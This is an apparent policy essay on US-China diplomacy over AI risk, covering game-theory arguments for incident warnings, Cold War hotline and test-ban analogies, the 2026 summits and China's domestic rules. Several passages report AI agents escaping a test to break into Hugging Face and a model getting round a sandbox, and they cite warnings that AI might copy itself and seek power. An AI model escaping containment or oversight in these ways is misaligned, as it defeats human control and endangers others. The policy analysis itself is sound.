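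They also called the accident risks of AI "subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". That was fair in 2021 but is now out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate, because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, at the British AI Security Institute. Neither incident frightened the public as Hiroshima did, so negotiators on AI still lack the visceral example of danger that the atomic negotiators had.

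Chinese officials wrote about losing control of AI well before these incidents. A safety framework issued under the internet regulator's guidance in September 2024 said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and then compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, the 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website warned of a threat to human survival.

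Qing Yuan went further in *Qiushi* in November 2026, writing that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that no country could handle such dangers alone. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Outside the government, Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, asks whether people can keep control of something that already reasons better than they do. He expects relations with AI to be dangerous as long as people deceive and fight one another (唐, 2026, *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*).

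This difference makes agreement easier, because it gives each country a selfish reason to want the other to be careful. Suppose each has an independent 5 percent chance of building a system that escapes and harms everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 9.8 percent. If either country halves its own risk, the total falls to about 7.4 percent. Better safeguards against accidents with Soviet bombs would have helped Americans much less, because the main danger to them was a bomb working as intended.

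The calculation matters only if leaders believe in the danger, and Beijing may not believe in it enough. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that Beijing dismisses American "fearmongering" and that its more immediate worry is people using AI to tear society apart. Chen's list of six risks includes one to the security of the political regime. A party that mainly fears unrest can tighten its rules at home without Washington's help. Belief in the danger could also make matters worse if each government decided that only its own laboratories were careful enough to build such systems.

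The warnings might also serve a diplomatic purpose, as Gromyko's call for a ban on atomic weapons did. Qing Yuan uses them to argue against export controls and in favour of the UN and a new AI organisation based in Shanghai. But diplomacy cannot explain all of the warnings, because the 2024 framework was addressed to Chinese developers and the rules for AI agents involve costly work for Chinese companies.

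Because rival blocs cannot soon reach a full agreement, Qing Yuan recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, rather than with the danger the article treats as most alarming.

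## Does a rival's determination to build make talks about risk futile?

The evidence suggests that Beijing will go on building AI, and the chips to run it, whatever Washington offers, so asking it to stop is probably a waste of time. But a government can be determined to have a technology and still not want to be harmed by it, so talks about accidents or misuse could be useful. Anyone who rejects such talks has to show either that a state bent on building gains nothing from precautions, or that discussing precautions with it does more harm than good. Most serious critics of talks with China emphasize the second argument.

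### The case against talking

The strongest case comes from Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on policy towards both Moscow and Beijing and led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about a terrorist with a dangerous model, and so treats safety talks as a way to get technology. His main evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to describe the gravest shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

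McGuire also expects China to treat any limit on its AI as arms control. He says prominent Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which the strongest countries try to keep their lead, and partly blame the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions to Washington. Officials who hold these views will be slow to make concessions.

Talks may also give China more time. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, sets out this objection in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, although he favours talks. Long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which is almost certainly what Beijing wants in some areas. If Washington postponed new export controls for the sake of a negotiation, Chinese laboratories could use the extra months to catch up. McGuire thought they were only eight months behind, so even a short delay could matter.

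Another worry is that talks reveal secrets. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI channel with Beijing would probably involve theft of intellectual property. American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial meetings of academics and retired officials, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

Finally, talks may produce promises that nobody can check. The R Street Institute gives two historical warnings. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. By the time Japan left the treaty system in 1934, the others had spent years planning their fleets around those limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest germ weapons programs in history. AI would be harder to police than battleships because it has no equivalent of tonnage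 to measure.

Kimmel also cites a more recent failure, a 2015 agreement in which China and the United States promised not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. It was short-lived and impossible to enforce, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

These are good reasons to be careful about what Washington offers and signs. But McGuire himself would accept a dialogue limited to safety if Washington tightened its export controls at the same time. The R Street Institute also welcomes talks and opposes only binding agreements.

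### The replies

Washington can refuse demands for chips, as it did in 2024. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks in which the two governments already argue about them. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that experts disagree about whether safety talks require tighter or looser controls. An adviser to the Chinese government, quoted in *Deep mutual distrust*, says Beijing may no longer need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because its laboratories have released a run of impressive models.

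This remark also casts doubt on McGuire's remedy. He wants export controls tight enough to widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and he thinks Beijing would then accept an agreement, since a deal would also restrain the Americans. But China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind. Kimmel sees the same pattern in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. More pressure could therefore postpone the talks that McGuire hopes it will produce. McGuire could fairly reply that nobody has yet tested a lead that large.

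The objection about delay applies only if Washington postpones action while it talks. In November 2026, Washington restricted the renting of chips even though the two governments were discussing AI again. Trump's remark about a possible delay in acting against Megaspeed suggests the risk is real, but Washington can avoid it by deciding in advance that controls will not wait for the talks.

Some former American officials think the exchange of information favours Washington. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes, failures and vulnerabilities. She called this a matter of self-preservation (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

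Chu's argument is useful because it does not depend on Beijing being sincere. An insincere delegation still shows which subjects it avoids and what it asks for, though it may show little else. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier dialogue, complains that Chinese diplomacy is too "scripted" for a subject as new and fluid as AI. Chu also spoke of learning how to exploit Chinese vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a good reason to keep its officials to their scripts. As the leader in AI, the United States has more technical secrets to lose, but it can limit the loss with the kind of restricted exchange on testing that Singer proposes.

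Others argue that rivalry makes talks more necessary. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks it would be deeply irresponsible for the United States and China to race ahead without discussing the risks. Mark Beall makes a similar argument in Townhall (2026). He accepts that Chinese companies cheat, copy American models and steal chips, but argues that a dangerous system from a Chinese company threatens Beijing as well as Washington, so the two can coordinate without trusting each other.

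### A two-stage example

Suppose that countries A and B each decide whether to build a powerful technology. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B forgoes it | B builds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A forgoes it** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A builds it** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by building, whether or not B builds. Building gets A 4 instead of 3 if B forgoes the technology, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. The same is true of B, so both build and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to forgo the technology doesn't help unless each country can check that the other is keeping its promise, and in 1946 nobody found a form of checking that both Washington and Moscow would accept. At this stage, the argument that talks are futile holds.

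In the second stage both countries have built the technology, and an accident in either would lower each country's payoff by 20. A precaution lowers the payoff of the country that adopts it by 0.2 and cuts the chance of an accident by 2.5 percentage points, about what a country would achieve by halving a 5 percent risk of its own. This reduction in risk is worth 0.025 × 20 = 0.5 to each country, whichever one adopts the precaution.

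A country that adopts the precaution alone may also lose ground to its rival, for example by releasing a product later. Call this loss r, and suppose that the rival gains the same amount. Compared with taking no precautions, the results are:

| | B does not adopt | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not adopt** | A 0, B 0 | A 0.5 + r, B 0.3 − r |
| **A adopts** | A 0.3 − r, B 0.5 + r | A 0.8, B 0.8 |

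If B does nothing, adopting the precaution changes A's result by 0.3 − r. If B has already adopted it, A gets 0.8 by adopting it too and 0.5 + r by not adopting it, so the difference is again 0.3 − r. Each country therefore adopts the precaution on its own only when r is below 0.025 × 20 − 0.2 = 0.3.

This condition does not depend on how determined a country is to build. Both countries were certain to build, and each may still take precautions for its own sake. When r is above 0.3, they face a prisoner's dilemma again, because each would gain 0.8 if both adopted the precaution but does better by leaving it to the other. Precautions reduce the damage, but even in the best case each country ends up with 1.8, compared with the 3 it would have had if neither had built in the first stage.

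### Cheap precautions and costly ones

Incident warnings may well pass the test. A government gives up little by sending one, and telling a rival that a model has escaped from a test does not show it how to build the model. A warning could still embarrass the sender or reveal a weakness, so r would not be zero. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing forum in which the two governments would agree on what counts as an incident, exchange information, notify each other of incidents, and review them afterwards. These steps would require much less of both governments than limits on development.

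Governments may have reason to talk even when a precaution is worth taking alone. A warning line needs somebody at both ends, and governments may also misjudge the danger. If A believed that the precaution cut the risk by only 1 percentage point, the benefit would be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, exactly equal to what A gives up by taking it, and A would refuse if taking it also meant losing any ground. Good evidence from B that the precaution cuts the risk by more than that could change A's mind.

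China and the United States have begun to produce comparable evidence about AI risks. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes an April 2026 visit to China by three American researchers, who concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue on loss of control. CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees signs that the two countries are beginning to agree that AI safety is important.

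Even so, companies do not take every easy precaution without being prompted. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any model in the previous year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI reported in Jewish World Review. The others may have tested their models privately, and they may have thought that publishing the results would hurt their business or bring no benefit.

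Slowing development is much harder. Suppose a country that slows down gives up 0.6, cuts the risk by the same 2.5 points, and gives its rival an advantage of 1 if it slows down alone. If both slow down, each gains 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. If only one does, it loses 1.1, while its rival, having promised to slow down but secretly carried on, gains 1.5.

If each country has a chance p of catching the other cheating in time, and both then drop the precaution and gain nothing, cheating is worth 1.5 × (1 − p) on average, while keeping the promise is worth 0.4. The agreement holds only if p is above about 73 percent. For the less demanding precaution, which subtracts 0.2 from the value to the country taking it, an r of 0.5 would also require an agreement, but a 20 percent chance of catching cheating would sustain it. A slowdown therefore needs substantial inspection from the start, whereas incident warnings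 can begin with little or none.

McGuire thinks any AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify. If he is right, a slowdown is impossible for now, whatever the two leaders say. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the governments should discuss one anyway, which makes sense if they discuss how to check compliance. Gewirtz and Sheehan's *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) argues that neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to talk about.

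People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful about even modest measures. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, the leading topics also included biological and chemical weapons and the danger from terrorists and other non-state groups. He recruited the panel largely from his own contacts, so the scores are a rough guide at best. Still, it is informative that former officials who saw value in cooperation expected most of it to fail. They know how often talks with Beijing have collapsed over unrelated quarrels.

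### What the example leaves out

People who disagree about AI talks disagree mainly about the size of r, which the example assumes. If the first country to build superhuman AI would dominate all the others, r is enormous and even a week's delay fails the test. If leads soon disappear, r is small. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, takes the second view. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and argues that a government should not give up lasting safety for such a brief advantage. McGuire thinks Washington could make the lead last by closing gaps in its export controls. Both may be partly right, because a lead that is short under present policies could last longer under stricter ones.

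The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker, though a government may want a precaution that its companies resist, or the reverse. It leaves out other countries and anyone who downloads a published model, so two careful governments may reduce the risk by less than the example assumes. The disaster may not hurt both sides equally, and talks take time and can expose secrets. But real governments deal with each other for decades and can punish cheating later, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

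The division into stages is another simplification. A state either had an atomic bomb or did not, but AI develops continuously, and a country may be taking precautions against today's models while deciding whether to build something much more dangerous. The rivals' words and actions can also change the first-stage payoffs. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that an American crash program might provoke the race it was meant to win. He is answering the claim that China would race for a decisive advantage in AI anyway, so Washington should not bother with diplomacy. In early 2025, he saw little sign that the Chinese government sought such an advantage, but some Chinese companies have since moved closer to self-improving AI. Still, a rival's determination can depend partly on what the other side does. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, the Soviet Union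 turned a small atomic project into a crash program within two weeks.

### The hotline and the test ban

The Cold War is a rough test of the two-stage example. The Soviet Union insisted on building an atomic bomb and got one in 1949. In 1963, it made two agreements with the United States on the dangers of having such weapons.

| | Hotline | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 20 June 1963 | 5 August 1963 |
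| What it limited | No weapons; it reduced the risk of war through accident or misunderstanding | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| What it left alone | All weapons and tests | Underground tests, and the number and design of weapons |
| Time from first proposal | 14 months from an American proposal of April 1962 | Over eight years from May 1955 |
| Preceding crisis | Cuba, October 1962 | Cuba, October 1962 |

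The hotline was a teleprinter link, though people later pictured it as a red telephone. The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) provided for a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Each government agreed to maintain the equipment on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. President Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

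The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a hotline at once, even though it cost almost nothing and gave neither side an advantage. In April 1962 the United States proposed rapid communications between heads of government as part of a draft disarmament treaty. That July the Soviet Union proposed something similar, but as an inseparable part of its own disarmament program. Neither government objected to the link itself, but tying it to broader disarmament proposals prevented an early agreement. Beijing created the same problem when it used to tie AI talks to chip controls.

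In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. In December the United States proposed several measures to reduce the risk of war, this time making clear that they could be adopted separately. The two governments signed the hotline agreement six months later. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean.

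The test ban took much longer because it required more of both sides. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, describe the first Soviet proposal, in May 1955, as largely propaganda because it came with a demand to close all foreign military bases. In the summer of 1958, an international group of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing for almost three years while they negotiated. But the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union resisted them. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated the number of weapons they could deliver. China might object to a count of its chips for a similar reason.

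In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested banning only tests in the atmosphere, which could be detected from outside the country conducting them. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing and refused. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not accept a ban that left out underground tests until July 1963. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

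They succeeded by dropping the part that needed inspectors. They also kept r small, since both countries could go on developing weapons underground. Kennedy won over his generals by promising them a large program of underground tests. The shared danger was radioactive fallout, which harmed the countries that caused it. In 1959, fallout from the tests had turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States. The treaty resembles a precaution against AI that might escape its maker's control, because both address a danger to the country that creates it.

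The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. Kimball and Boese also think it weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible harm. A successful agreement on AI incidents could likewise weaken pressure for harder measures if politicians treated it as a substitute for them. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed* recounts that France and China were asked to join the treaty but refused. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

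### Early talks or late ones

Both agreements may only be evidence that talks work after a crisis has frightened both sides, which would be an argument against early engagement. They came long after the Soviet bomb and within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. McGuire makes this argument about China. He says that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced no substantive results before the missile crisis, and that Chinese leaders have never been through anything similar. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks that concrete steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

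The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 is a partial exception. It was a real result, reached without a treaty or inspectors. But it also supports the critics, because nothing bound either side to continue it. When Moscow resumed testing, it carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

A better reply is that the earlier talks prepared the agreements that the crisis made acceptable. The proposal for direct communications already existed six months before the Cuban missile crisis, and the delegates who signed the hotline agreement were already meeting in a standing disarmament committee in Geneva. PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, traces the hotline idea to 1954, but the official American account mentions only a Soviet proposal that year for safeguards against surprise attack. For the test ban, experts had studied detection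 in 1958, and the partial ban that Khrushchev accepted was close to the one he had refused in 1961. Both sides had also learned from years of argument that inspection was the obstacle.

This reply is stronger for the test ban than for the hotline agreement, which diplomats could probably have drafted from scratch in a few weeks. It also doesn't show that the treaty would have taken longer without the earlier talks, since Khrushchev's change of mind mattered more than any draft. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* begins with the Baruch Plan and counts more than 17 years of frustration. But that plan would have denied Moscow the bomb altogether, so its failure is weak evidence on whether a narrower agreement was possible in the 1950s.

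Waiting for a crisis to bring about an agreement is also dangerous. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to manage the Cuban crisis without a hotline, and they might not have survived to learn from it. McGuire rejects waiting because it would mean gambling on a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's mind. His objection therefore supports preparing now, though he would combine this with more pressure than others want.

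Talks about AI can no longer come as early as the ones Niels Bohr proposed. He wanted to approach Moscow in 1944, before the United States or the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. The United States and China both already have powerful models, as both Cold War rivals had the bomb by the 1950s, so talks about accidents today are closer to the talks of that decade. Talks now would be early mainly in the sense that no AI disaster has yet forced the two governments to act.

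Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recommended a hotline like the Cold War one two years before the 2026 summits. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments also need to talk regularly. Godek and Elmgren find that such contacts last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some practical value in them. They use as their model an agreement between the U.S. and Chinese militaries to consult each other about safety at sea.

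In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They did so without a disaster on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis to push them. But the channel will be useful only if both sides answer it, and China has failed to answer before. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on an emergency telephone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

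## What have Washington and Beijing managed to discuss?

Between May 2024 and November 2026 the American and Chinese governments produced a shared commitment on nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI and an agreement to open a channel for AI incidents. For most of that time Washington was restricting chip sales to China, and Beijing was rejecting many of the chips it could still buy. Talks about risk can evidently continue during a dispute over chips, but it is much less clear that they have made anyone safer.

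### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*) but issued no joint document.

The delegations seem to have come for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and saw the meeting as a way to manage security risks. Beijing saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. McGuire's complaint that China sent diplomats to a technical meeting is only partly fair, since several technical ministries and the internet regulator took part in supporting roles.

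That August, the Chinese account of a meeting between Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, made a second round seem likely (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it did not happen. In September 2026, Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another official dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

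In November 2024 Biden and Xi got further than their officials had, agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in almost the same words but offered no way to check it. It also applies only to the decision, so an AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could still lead a human to launch. CISS, the Tsinghua University centre, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two countries to find red lines that both can accept. About two weeks after the leaders' statement, Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

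### Two summits and a trade meeting

Official talks resumed in 2026, mostly around meetings between Trump and Xi.

| Meeting in 2026 | Result on AI | Who announced it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A decision to hold government talks | Beijing | A date and an agenda |
| Trade consultations, September | A first exchange on AI | Both governments | Published conclusions |
| White House, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both, in separate texts | A definition of an incident |
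| Shenzhen, November | A call to keep AI under human control | Beijing | Any mechanism |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | Trump and Bessent | A text and Chinese confirmation |

After the May summit, Beijing was much keener than Washington to be seen talking about AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and two new boards for trade and investment, but did not mention AI. The news that the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI came from a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman on 19 May, as China's state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The next month, the party newspaper *People's Daily* called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, Tian reported in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist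 Party mouthpiece says*.

The dispute over distillation and theft was already under way. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists, among the disputes surrounding the May meeting, a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two governments would discuss the risks of their most powerful models and the tensions their competition causes.

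Many in China suspected that Washington's interest in talks was a trick. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese state media and commentators who thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and who expected it to tighten its controls anyway. Washington did tighten them in November, but that does not show the commentators were right about its motives. McGuire is just as suspicious of Beijing's motives.

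On 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington, US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating concerns about AI (Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026)). A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

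Discussion of AI risk had thus moved from diplomats and security officials to the people who negotiate tariffs. One advantage is that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, meet often and report to leaders who want results. But the same officials now handle both AI safety and export controls, which Kimmel wanted to keep apart. A fight over tariffs could easily interrupt a discussion of AI accidents.

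Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). When the talks ended on 25 September, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel, and Beijing confirmed both the next day.

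The two governments published separate lists of results, which match closely on AI:

- The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this text.
- Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". This version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

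Neither passage mentions chips, distillation or limits on what either country may build. Beijing also listed an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter for AI too, given the unanswered call of 2023, but Beijing listed it separately from the AI channel and did not connect the two.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

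### "Super intelligence"

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. According to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An "SI incident" is therefore any AI incident, and a dialogue on SI need not concern AI that is smarter than humans.

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new name. Beijing's English text of the same results uses "AI" throughout. In November, Chinese officials used the equivalent of "super intelligence" when summarising Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI when summarising Xi's. The two governments' accounts differ even on what they agreed to call the technology, so it is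 sensible to be careful with anything that only one of them reports.

### The incident channel

The channel is the most concrete result of 2026, and its best use would be to prevent a misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked computers in China, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick warning through it could persuade them otherwise.

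In the September consultations, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The published agreement dropped that qualification without replacing it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what each government would tell the other. Bessent has since said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. But on 17 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 memorandum that set up the US-Soviet hotline was more specific, and even named the cities its cable would pass through.

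These details would have mattered in the summer of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the incident was serious and involved an American model, so Bessent's description would cover it. A definition based on national security might not, and no Chinese system seems to have been in danger. The escape of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from a sandbox in August is harder to classify. The model was Chinese, but anyone could download the weights, and the British AI Security Institute was running the test, so Beijing could not have warned Washington unless somebody had told it first.

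A written threshold would also make embarrassing accidents easier to report, because officials could send warnings routinely instead of deciding each time whether to admit a failure.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what Singer had proposed. Bessent's statement was only an expectation and included no commitment to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

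### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, Washington had announced its new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies.

Xi went ahead with the meeting and raised AI at it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account, Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", their term for a calmer relationship, but neither Xinhua account mentions AI as part of it.

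The American accounts go further. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Because nobody has defined the guardrails and only the American side has mentioned them, they are a sign of interest at most.

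The most important claim came a day later from Bessent, who told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions and counted this among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without an order would break the first rule and probably satisfy the second. Armed forces already use such weapons, so the wording would decide whether the understanding required them to change anything.

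Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions military decisions. Xi's remark about human control is broad enough to include them. Bessent may have been reporting a fuller conversation than Beijing published, or he may have read a specific promise into a general remark. In 2024 both governments published the nuclear commitment, which made it awkward for either to deny later. Until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen understanding or someone releases a text, it is best treated as an American description of what Xi said.

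Trump and Xi passed up a good opportunity that day to put something about AI in writing. They and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows that it does not mention AI, even to repeat the 2024 commitment, which Russia could have joined. The leaders also set no timetable for the dialogue. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

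### The November round and Miami

It is unclear whether the round of the AI dialogue due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes described it as still to come, and Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen do not mention it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. That would keep to the wording of the September agreement, but the conversation lasted an hour and also covered Taiwan, tariffs and farm exports, so it cannot have left much time for comparing methods of testing models.

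Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to discuss unresolved tariff issues there, including the future of a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami is more likely to come from the leaders' own meeting than from the G20.

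### What binds Chinese developers at home

A promise from Beijing is worth more if Chinese companies have to carry it out, but most of what China has published about the gravest AI dangers is advice. Its safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 describe risks and recommend precautions but do not set penalties.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. Among other things, they promised to test their models by trying to provoke unsafe behavior. The commitments are voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily tell which companies keep them because many developers do not publish their safety results.

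China also has a rough equivalent of the British AI Security Institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. It gives foreign officials and researchers somebody to talk to. Some of its members can test models for extreme risks, but the association has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

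China's binding rules deal mostly with problems other than loss of control. Under measures in effect since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The accompanying technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights, but not loss of control.

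The 2023 measures also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test that involved no customers, so the measures would probably not cover a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory. The instructions that regulators gave to developers of AI agents in May 2026 are more relevant, since they concern agents that behave improperly.

Chinese regulators already review models and can keep a service off the market, so Beijing could add tests for loss of control without building a new regulatory system. It would have more trouble regulating what laboratories do before release. Because no rule requires these tests today, Chinese negotiators cannot assure Washington that every leading developer runs them.

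### How much chip policy explains

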